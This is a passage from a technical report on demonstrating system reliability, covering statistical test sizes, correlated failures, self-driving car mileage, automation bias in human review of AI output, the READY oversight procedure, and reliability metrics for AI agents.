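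Redundancy doesn't avoid the need for many trials either, because separately written programs can share errors. Suppose three such programs vote on each answer, and each is wrong once in a million times. If their mistakes were independent, at least two would be wrong together about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure makes another's more likely.

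In a valve cell, too, only trials of the whole cell would show how often the detector misses a hand and the worker also fails to pull back. If each failure happens one time in 1,000, multiplying the rates gives one contact in a million, but that assumes the failures are independent. Dim light may cause both by hiding the hand from the camera and the moving arm from the worker.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing most strongly for its highest safety integrity level, but also notes that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate by such testing.

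### What prior evidence can add

Assessors rarely know nothing about a system before they test it. A Bayesian analysis expresses what they know as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini describe the prior by two numbers, a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of running another t hours without one is

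R(t) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

If an assessor starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and observes t₀ hours without failure, the probability that the system runs another t hours without failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the system therefore has only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure.

When a = 1, b acts like b hours of failure-free running that the assessor counts in the system's favor before testing. For even odds of a million failure-free hours after a failure-free test of 1,000 hours, the assessor must start with b = 999,000. Littlewood and Strigini also conclude from a similar example that the assessor essentially has to start with the belief that the test was meant to support.

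For less extreme claims, prior evidence can save a great deal of testing. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which asks the assessor for only a few beliefs and then assumes the least favourable prior that fits them. The main belief is a confidence θ that the system meets an engineering goal ε, a failure rate much lower than the rate p in the claim. For a test without failures, their result at 95% confidence comes to approximately

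n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

Suppose a system is claimed to fail at most once in 1,000 trials, and its builders aimed for at most once in 100,000. An assessor who is 90% confident before testing that the builders met their goal needs about 750 trials without a failure to support the claim, a quarter of the usual 2,995. An assessor who is only 10% confident needs about 5,200.

At a prior confidence of 95%, the formula gives zero trials, because the assessor already believes the claim as strongly as required. If that confidence is unjustified, the assessor is relying on opinion instead of trials. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the confidence on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means.

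Bloomfield and Rushby describe how a justified prior can support a gradual release. Given strong confidence that the system contains no faults, n hours of testing without a failure support a prediction of about 10n more failure-free hours. A manufacturer might test for 10,000 hours, then release enough copies to accumulate 100,000 hours of use in the first year. If those hours pass without a failure, they support a larger release in the second year. Early users bear more risk than later ones because there is less evidence when they start. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this ethically sound if the initial risk is already tolerable.

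### Operators who repeat the same trial

The calculations so far rest on three assumptions:

- the trials follow the operational profile of real use;
- the outcome of each trial is independent of the others;
- the system stays the same during the test and afterwards.

Violating the first can make a test with no failures worthless. The hand detector from the glove example, which misses one bare hand in 10,000, has a 74% chance of completing 2,995 bare-hand trials without a miss. But where workers wear gloves half the time, it misses about 1 hand in 200, five times the rate of 1 in 1,000 that the test seemed to rule out.

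Independence fails in almost every test with people, because each operator usually performs many trials. Somebody with a habit of leaning over the bench will do so again and again. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two trials by the same operator, and let each operator perform m of the N trials. Every such pair adds to the uncertainty of the observed failure rate. Its variance is

p(1 − p)/N × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

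The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing N by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would estimate the rate equally well:

N_eff = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If 20 operators perform 50 trials each and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 5.9, so the 1,000 trials provide about as much information as 169 independent ones. If no trial fails, the assessor can rule out failure rates above about 1.8%, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 trials were independent.

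Adding more trials for the same operators has little effect, so it is better to recruit more operators. With 20 operators and this correlation, the effective number of trials cannot exceed 200, however many trials each operator completes. To reach 299 effective trials, the assessor needs 36 operators at 50 trials each (1,800 in total) or 84 operators at five trials each (420 in total).

The effective sample size is only a rule of thumb for a test without failures, because the exact reduction depends on how the operators differ. If their failure rates follow a beta distribution, a common model for rates that vary between people, the same 1,000 failure-free trials provide about as much evidence as 350 independent ones. The assessor also can't estimate ρ from a test without failures, so it has to come from earlier data or be set to a cautious value.

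Machine failures also cluster. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several causes: inputs may drift into a region that the software handles badly and stay there, a first failure may corrupt the software's memory, or conditions may grow steadily harsher. The paper also reports that, in some scenarios, a test with no failures justifies less confidence than a test with a few. One explanation is that a long run without failures could come from a reliable system or from an unreliable one whose successes and failures arrive in long streaks, while a few isolated failures are evidence against streaks.

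### Updates and people who adapt

Trials run before a software update may not count as evidence about the updated version. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, possibly worse than the old one. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time without the repair causing a failure.

Zhao and colleagues calculate this for a self-driving car. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is enough to support a claim given their strong prior. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse than A, B needs no further miles. At 99% certainty, B needs about 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million, about 2.5 times as far as A drove.

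Frequent updates therefore limit how low a failure rate testing can demonstrate. If the valve cell's supplier changes the detector every two weeks, each version is used for about 4,000 reaches, at 50 an hour over ten working days. An assessor who gives no credit to earlier versions can never show that the contact rate is below about 1 in 1,300.

Freezing the software doesn't keep the cell constant, because the worker is part of the cell and changes with experience. A worker who has learned to trust the arm reaches in faster and later, which alters the operational profile. That trust comes from earlier successes, so each outcome depends partly on earlier ones. The assessor has to continue the test until the worker's behaviour settles, and check it again after the cell has been in use for some time.

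### The miles behind self-driving cars

Traffic in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule n ≈ 3/p, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock (2016) popularized this calculation in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*. They concluded that demonstrating reliability could take billions of miles, and called for new test methods and adaptable regulation. Chakra (2022), in *Exiting the Simulation*, quotes their upper range as hundreds of billions of miles.

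Measuring the rate of less severe events takes far fewer miles because they happen more often. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Bishop read from RAND's graph that a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. Thomas (2016), replying in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that this holds only if the test miles include the same conditions, with the same range and frequency, as the human drivers faced.

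The total that seemed remote in 2016 no longer does. Zhao and colleagues report that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads by 2020, and more than 10 billion in simulation. The simulated miles count only to the extent that the simulator can be trusted. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) gives a total of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. According to Waymo's analysis of those miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

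This is strong evidence about injury crashes on the roads where the cars drove. For the death rate, 270 million miles is just short of the 275 million required if no one dies, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. The miles also span several years of software changes and new cities. Above all, Waymo gathered most of them while already carrying passengers, so they couldn't have informed the decision to start the service.

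Events in November 2026 showed the limits of an average. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after three of them had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the department also cited an incident involving highway patrol vehicles. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the department called the driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

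Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted, so a count of injury crashes would not include these events. For the road crew behind the barrier, a car entering the closure is already a failure. The three cars are weaker evidence than three independent failures, since they presumably ran similar software and met the same closure. The department noted that such incursions had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps after similar incidents in May. This illustrates the uncertainty about repairs that Littlewood and Strigini described.

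A large total can contain very few trials of a rare situation. If Waymo's cars met a freeway construction closure once in every million miles, 270 million miles would include about 270 closures. Even if the cars handled every one correctly, 270 trials would be too few to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100.

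## Measuring the human and the AI as one system

Many collaborative systems depend on a person to catch the AI's mistakes but, as in the valve cell, the two may fail together. If an AI errs in 5% of cases and its reviewer misses 10% of errors in general, multiplying the rates gives 0.5%, or one uncaught error in 200 cases. But if the reviewer misses 40% of the errors that this particular AI makes, the result is 2%, or one in 50. The correct formula is

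P(both fail) = P(AI errs) × P(reviewer misses the error | AI errs)

where the vertical bar means "given that". To measure the second factor, an assessor has to watch reviewers deal with the errors that the AI really makes.

Human reviewers can miss more than 40% of errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which researchers planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians who reviewed the drafts caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors.

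### Shared blind spots

The same cases may be hard for both the person and the machine. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, analysed this problem for software that marks suspicious features on mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer. Suppose half of all cancers are easy to see and half are hard. The software misses 1% of the easy ones and 9% of the hard ones, which averages 5%. The reader misses 2% and 18%, which averages 10%. Even if the reader never sees the software's marks, both miss 0.02% of the easy cancers and 1.62% of the hard ones. The average is 0.82%, well above the 0.5% that multiplying the two averages would give. In general,

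P(both fail) = P_M × P_H + cov(P_M, P_H)

where P_M and P_H are the failure probabilities of the machine and the human, averaged over all cases in the first term. The covariance measures how far the two probabilities rise and fall together from case to case. Here it adds 0.32 percentage points. A negative covariance would mean that each tends to succeed where the other is weak. Software that finds the cancers readers usually miss can therefore be very useful even if it is much worse at finding the others.

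Before adopting a language model, hospitals could measure how often it makes errors on the same cases as their clinicians. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that clinicians first record a diagnosis for each case without help. Evaluators then run a fixed version of the model on the same information and score both answers against a reference standard. In their worked example, the clinician alone is wrong in 80 of 1,000 cases, the model alone in 60, and both in 15. In total, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many. The clinician is wrong in 20% of the cases the model gets wrong, compared with 8.6% of the cases it gets right.

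Such an audit needs many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if joint errors exceed, for example, 1.2 times the number expected if errors were independent. With 1,000 cases, chance alone would produce only about seven joint errors, too few to tell whether the true rate is below that limit. A pair whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits of this size, and 60% of audits with 20,000 cases. These figures are illustrative, and Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such an audit of its own cases.

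Evidence from another field suggests that models' mistakes resemble one another's more than they resemble people's. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested how well people and four AI models detect synthetic images of the kind someone might submit as legal evidence. The study compared which of 999 images each rater got right, and found correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 between models and 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. A person is therefore likely to be a more independent check on a model than a second model is, provided that neither sees the other's answer first.

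### Automation bias

A reviewer who does see the AI's answer may be misled by it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. For readers who see the software's marks, Strigini and colleagues use a different formula:

P(H fails) = P(H fails | M succeeds) × P(M succeeds) + P(H fails | M fails) × P(M fails)

The human H makes the final decision with help from the machine M, so every human failure is a failure of the whole system. An assessor has to estimate both conditional rates with the person and the machine working together, because data on readers working alone may no longer apply.

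*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examines how often readers fail when the software has failed. Twenty readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with the software's marks. Thirty sets contained cancers, and the software had missed 20 of these, a much larger share than usual. On average, the readers recalled only 52% of the patients with cancer for further tests. The cases might have been difficult, so 19 other readers examined the same films without the software. They found significantly more of the cancers, and the difference was greatest for those the software had missed. The researchers planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first, so they could not randomly assign readers to the two groups, and differences between the readers may explain part of the gap.

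An average can hide this kind of harm. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) found no average effect of the software in a set of mammogram readings, but the software had helped weaker readers and hindered stronger ones.

A more recent experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, gives an idea of how large the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. If an AI erred in 5% of cases and its users reacted this way, both would be wrong in 2.7% to 4% of cases, compared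 with about 1% if the suggestions did not influence the users. Radiologists might react differently to a real product that is wrong less often.

Training does not remove the effect. NEJM Clinician describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT, which gave one group error-free advice and the other advice in which the researchers had inserted serious errors. About 70% of the physicians consulted it. Those who received the flawed advice lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, according to Amoei and colleagues. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that showing the AI's reasons does not consistently reduce automation bias either, and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more when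 an answer is harder to check.

It may help if the clinician and the model each answer before seeing the other's answer. Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before they see the model's. The model should also answer before it sees the clinician's. In 58 cases sampled from another trial, the model repeated every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered after seeing the list, and in 3% when it answered first.

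### How READY tests an agent with its reviewers

In September 2026, researchers at the company Scale AI published Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), a procedure that tests an AI agent together with its oversight policy, the rule that decides which outputs a person reviews. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, apply it to clinical audits. The agent searches a patient's record to answer a question, for example whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It returns a verdict and states how confident it is. The procedure has five steps:

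1. Define success for a single case in advance. For the audits, success is a verdict that matches the reference answer. An organisation can add conditions, such as citing the right evidence.
2. Run the agent on representative cases and record its outputs, its costs and whether it succeeded.
3. On part of the cases, called the development set, choose the cheapest oversight policy that reaches the target reliability. The audit study used a confidence threshold: the organisation accepts verdicts at or above it and sends the rest to a clinician.
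4. Freeze the policy.
5. Apply it to the remaining cases, and qualify the system only if the lower confidence bound on its reliability reaches the target.

The last step needs fresh cases because the threshold that scores best out of many on the development set does so partly by luck. For the same reason, anyone who adjusts the threshold after seeing the final results has to collect new cases and test again.

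For a policy of this kind, the reliability of the whole system is

R = c·a + (1 − c)·a_h

Here c is the share of cases that the organisation accepts without review, a is the agent's success rate on those cases, and a_h is the success rate on the cases that go to a person.

Measuring a_h on a random sample of records can overstate R, because the agent passes the clinician the cases it is least sure of, and these may be harder for the clinician as well. Suppose the organisation accepts 70% of the agent's verdicts, 85% of which are correct, and the clinician audits the rest. If the clinician is right on 75% of the cases the agent passes on and would be right on about 96% of the others, a random sample would put their accuracy at about 90%. Using a_h = 0.90 gives R = 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.865, but the correct value is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.82. With a target of 85%, the system would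 appear to pass when it actually fails. Automation bias could lower a_h further if the clinician reads the agent's report first.

An organisation may not know a_h when it tests an agent. It can then calculate the break-even value, the lowest a_h at which the frozen policy still qualifies. If Y is the target and L is the lower confidence bound on a, the policy qualifies when c·L + (1 − c)·a_h is at least Y. The break-even value is therefore

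a_h(min) = (Y − c·L) / (1 − c)

This turns an assumption about reviewers into a requirement that the organisation can check.

### The clinical-audit study

Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 agent systems on 750 audits. They used half of the audits to choose thresholds and the other half to test them. On the first half, GPT-5.4 gave the right verdict in 72.8% of audits and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of audits and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%.

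The difference comes from how well each agent's stated confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong verdict are picked at random, Sonnet 5 gave the right one higher confidence about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The published results imply that Sonnet 5 was right on about 84% of the verdicts accepted without review, and GPT-5.4 on about 78%. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence ranked the verdicts, so an organisation can't tell from a system's accuracy score how much review it needs.

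No clinician reviewed the escalated audits. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would resolve 90% of them correctly, whichever agent or threshold had selected them. The break-even value, which is the minimum reviewer accuracy at which a system would still qualify, was 67.7% for Sonnet 5, 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 89.0% for GPT-5.6-Luna, so GPT-5.6-Luna would fail at 88%. When the researchers repeated the procedure with an assumed accuracy of 80%, nine of the 16 systems reached the target only by sending every audit to a clinician.

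Checking such a requirement does not have to take long. If clinicians reviewed 60 audits that GPT-5.4 had escalated and made at most six mistakes, the organisation could be 95% confident that the clinicians' accuracy on such cases was above 80.5%.

The 76% target is very low. It permits almost one wrong audit in four, and three of the agents had already reached 75.7% on the first half without review. At a target of 85%, every system needed more than 90% of its audits reviewed. The definition of success was lenient too, since a correct verdict counted even if the agent had reached it improperly. When the researchers also required that an audit have no serious procedural defects, the share of audits under review, averaged over the targets they tried, rose from 53.0% to 69.8%.

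The gap between the two agents is also imprecise. An agent that states only a few different confidence values offers only a few possible thresholds, so its amount of review changes in jumps. Both agents overshot the target, with an estimated reliability of 85.6% for Sonnet 5 and 82.8% for GPT-5.4. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 had the same accuracy on the first half, and Qwen's confidence better predicted correctness, but Qwen needed 61.9% review against MiniMax's 33.9% because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points. Comparing agents over a range of targets avoids most of this problem.

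The final test did make a difference for GLM-5.2. The model's policy required review of only 10.9% of audits and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, just above the target. But the lower confidence bound was 72.5%, below the target, so the system didn't qualify.

### Whether the pair beats its better member

Under the study's assumptions, a clinician who audited every record would be right 90% of the time. Every agent was less accurate than that on the verdicts it kept, so combining the clinician with an agent could not improve on 90%. The agents save work but don't make the audits more accurate. An assessor has to measure the person alone, the AI alone and the two together to know what each side contributes.

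*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collects 370 comparisons from 106 experiments that measured the human and the AI as one system. The experiments appeared in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. To combine results on different scales, it uses Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

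On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Combinations also did worse than the better of the two in tasks that required a choice between set options (g = −0.27). In tasks that required creating something, they showed a gain of 0.19, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

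Experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, show both patterns. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

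These results apply mainly to systems in which a person makes the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as was the case in more than 95% of those studied. They provide little evidence about policies like those in READY, where the AI settles most cases and a person sees only the rest. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the pair. If a person and an AI are equally good, chance will still put one of them ahead in a small experiment, and the pair is then compared with that inflated score.

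Later work has qualified the finding without overturning it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall loss or gain when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed all 74 papers and found that most experiments gave participants little chance to learn, for example because nobody told them whether their decisions had been right. Experiments with such feedback had somewhat better results, although the evidence is tentative. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when participants also received feedback, and with losses when they did not. A short laboratory test without feedback may therefore underestimate a human–AI pair who will work together for months and see the consequences of their decisions.

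In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) published a successor that covers only generative AI. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also included the AI alone, the combinations did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but this was not a controlled comparison. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process, so the data probably contain some errors. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, it lags behind the latest models.

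Given the two analyses, an assessor can't safely assume that a human reviewer improves a strong AI. If the AI alone scores higher than the pair, the reviewer has lowered average performance. The reviewer may still be worth keeping, for example to stop the few errors that would do serious harm. Average accuracy will not show this benefit, so the assessor has to count those errors separately.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

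When a human-AI pair underperforms, the human may have trusted the AI too much or too little. To tell which, researchers ask people for a first judgement, show them the AI's advice and then record their final decision. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) describes each case with three digits, which mark the first judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision as right (1) or wrong (0). The code 100, for instance, stands for a clinician who was right at first, received wrong advice and followed it.

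If n stands for the number of cases with each code, two rates follow:

- resistance to wrong advice = n₁₀₁ / (n₁₀₁ + n₁₀₀)
- acceptance of right advice = n₀₁₁ / (n₀₁₁ + n₀₁₀)

Someone who always follows the AI scores 0% on the first rate and 100% on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. Campagner and colleagues call reliance appropriate when both rates exceed 50%.

Appropriate reliance doesn't guarantee that the pair beats both members, because the number of cases of each kind matters too. If the person never departs from an answer on which both agree, the pair beats the AI alone exactly when the person corrects more of the AI's wrong answers (n₁₀₁) than they overrule correct ones (n₀₁₀). Under the same assumption, the pair beats the person alone when n₀₁₁ is larger than n₁₀₀.

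Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven sets of clinical decisions, some with a real AI and some with a simulated one. Only three of the pairs beat both members. The rates below follow from the published counts for four of the seven:

| Task | Resistance to wrong advice | Acceptance of right advice | Accuracy of clinician alone | Accuracy of AI alone | Accuracy together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
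| Knee MRI scans | 91% | 16% | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 86% | 41% | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Spinal X-rays | 90% | 81% | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Colorectal videos | 64% | 77% | 77% | 73% | 80% |

Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their counts suggest that clinicians overruled the AI too often, which is the opposite of automation bias. In all four, clinicians resisted wrong advice at least 84% of the time but accepted right advice in at most 41% of the cases where they needed it. With the knee scans, they corrected the AI's mistakes in 202 cases and got 238 wrong by overruling correct advice.

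The two faults need different remedies, and a single accuracy figure for the human and AI together would not distinguish them. However, the measures require the person to make a judgement before seeing the AI's answer. In workplaces where people see the answer at once, an assessor has to change the procedure to collect that judgement, and the change may affect how much people rely on the AI.

### Team metrics and failure analysis

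Reliance is only one aspect of teamwork. *Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Fragiadakis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) reviews measures from medicine, manufacturing, finance, education and other fields. It divides collaborations into those led mainly by people, those led mainly by AI, and those in which both share decisions. A decision tree then helps an assessor choose measures of the team's goals, interaction and division of tasks. The measures cover accuracy, speed, trust, communication quality, and how well the people and the AI adapt to each other.

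Such catalogues help explain a failure rate. In the valve cell, a record of the worker's trust could show whether overconfidence caused a rise in contacts. But a high score for trust or communication doesn't show that a system is dependable, since people who trust an AI too much also report high trust. Fragiadakis and colleagues had not yet applied their framework in practice, so it is unclear which measures would predict failures.

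Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, describe a way to look for failures in the interaction between person and machine while a system is still being designed. Analysts first diagram what each side does as a loop of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. The two loops may run at different speeds. Next, analysts mark every point where information passes from one side to the other. At each point, they go through a general list of possible failures and rewrite the relevant ones to fit the system. Finally, they trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

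The general list includes questions about how accurate the machine's output is, whether its errors follow a pattern, and whether it gives the same answer to the same input. Other questions cover small changes in the input, uncertain data, and conditions at the edge of what the designers planned for. The analysts also ask whether people will use the output as the designers intended, use it for something else, or ignore it.

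The worked example is an imaginary AI that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. It was inspired by a December 2023 incident in which a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft with a fuel emergency sooner. The analysts consider a case where an aircraft unexpectedly asks to land and the controller cannot understand the AI's recommendation in time. Tracing forward to the consequences, they find that the controller may follow the recommendation blindly or learn to ignore the AI. Tracing back to the causes, they find that the situation may be at the edge of the AI's intended conditions, or that the recommended sequence may keep changing with small changes in the data.

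The method has clear limits as evidence because it produces no probabilities, and Larwood and colleagues leave the tracing step largely to the analyst's judgement. For measurement, it is mainly useful for designing tests. In this example, an assessor could have controllers handle unexpected landings while the recommended sequence keeps changing, and count how often they accept a bad sequence.

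## Reliability profiles for AI agents

A person who shares work with an AI agent has to decide which of its outputs to check, and the agent's average success rate doesn't help much. Suppose an airline's agent handles 90% of refund requests correctly while an employee supervises it. If the other 10% are exactly the requests for tickets bought with a voucher, the employee can handle those personally and leave the rest to the agent. But if the agent gets every kind of request wrong one time in ten, the employee has to check them all.

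### Success on every run

Evaluators can distinguish these two agents by giving them the same requests several times. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, define two measures for k independent attempts at a task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

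pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on each independent run has a pass^8 (the chance that all eight runs succeed) of only 43%, because 0.9⁸ is about 0.43. Its pass@8 (the chance that at least one of the eight succeeds) is almost exactly 100%. The agent that fails only on voucher tickets has the same average success rate, but its pass^8 over all requests is 90%.

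Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several attempts and keep one that works. Pass^k is more relevant for an agent that handles refunds, because two customers with the same claim should get the same answer.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k runs of a task, together with a test of customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer, and the grader compares the database at the end of the conversation with the correct final state. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single runs of the retail tasks but had a pass^8 of 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the agent must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

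*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that pass^k is an average over tasks. An update that fixes ten tasks and breaks ten others could leave the score unchanged, even though the supervising employee would have to learn which tasks the agent now fails. The paper proposes paired statistical tests that compare repeated runs of each task under two conditions.

### Consistency and robustness

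Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose a broader reliability profile in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The profile has twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Outcome consistency is the extent to which repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail. If p is the observed success rate on a task, the variance of the outcomes is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². The agent's score is the average over all T tasks:

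C_out = (1/T) Σ (2p − 1)²

A task solved in four of five runs scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and one solved in three of five scores 0.04. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, so the measure means little without the agent's accuracy.

An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average. All five runs agree one time in 16, which scores 1. They split four to one five times in 16, which scores 0.36, and three to two ten times in 16, which scores 0.04. The average is (1 + 5 × 0.36 + 10 × 0.04)/16 = 0.2. With K runs, the same agent averages 1/K, so evaluators should not compare scores from tests with different numbers of runs.

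The first published version of this measure mistakenly gave a score of 0 to every task with mixed outcomes, so four successes out of five scored the same as three out of five. The project's website, *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, explains the correction. Scores published before the correction, including the often-quoted range of 30% to 75%, are not comparable with current ones.

Two further measures compare the agent's actions from run to run. Distributional consistency compares how often the agent takes each kind of action, and sequence consistency compares the order of the actions. Suppose the refund agent looks up the booking, checks the fare rules and issues the refund in one run, but swaps the first two steps in another. The mix of actions is identical, so the distributional score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other means replacing two of the three actions, so the sequence score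 is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. An auditor might care about the difference in order even if both customers received their refunds.

Resource consistency covers cost, time and the number of calls to outside services. To score it, evaluators divide the standard deviation of each by its mean, average the results and raise e to the negative of that average. If each resource has a standard deviation of half its mean, the score is 0.61.

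Robustness has three measures, all with the same formula:

R = min(accuracy under changed conditions / normal accuracy, 1)

To test prompt robustness, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in five ways, using typos, abbreviations and fragments like those of real users. To test environment robustness, they changed data formats, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM", and renamed fields. To test fault robustness, they made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%, mostly through timeouts and server errors.

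The fault test is milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the published outline of the code, the test software retries a failed call up to three times before passing the fault to the agent, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so faults reach the agent in about 2% of calls.

A ratio of accuracies can also make a large rise in failures look small. In *ReliabilityBench* (2026), another test, agents fell from 96.9% to 88.1% accuracy when the evaluators altered the tasks. The ratio is 0.91, but the failure rate almost quadrupled, from 3.1% to 11.9%. *ReliabilityBench* also combines repeated runs, altered tasks and faults in one test, whereas Rabanser and colleagues changed one condition at a time. The combined test is closer to real use, where a badly worded request may well arrive while a tool is down.

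### Predictability and safety

Predictability concerns whether the agent's stated confidence helps people anticipate its failures. After each task, the evaluators ask the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. To measure calibration, or how well these ratings match actual success, they sort the N tasks into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence c_b in each bin with the success rate y_b:

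P_cal = 1 − Σ (n_b/N) |y_b − c_b|

where n_b is the number of tasks in the bin. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. The Brier score rewards both properties. If c is the confidence in a single task, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, it is

P_Brier = 1 − (1/N) Σ (c − y)²

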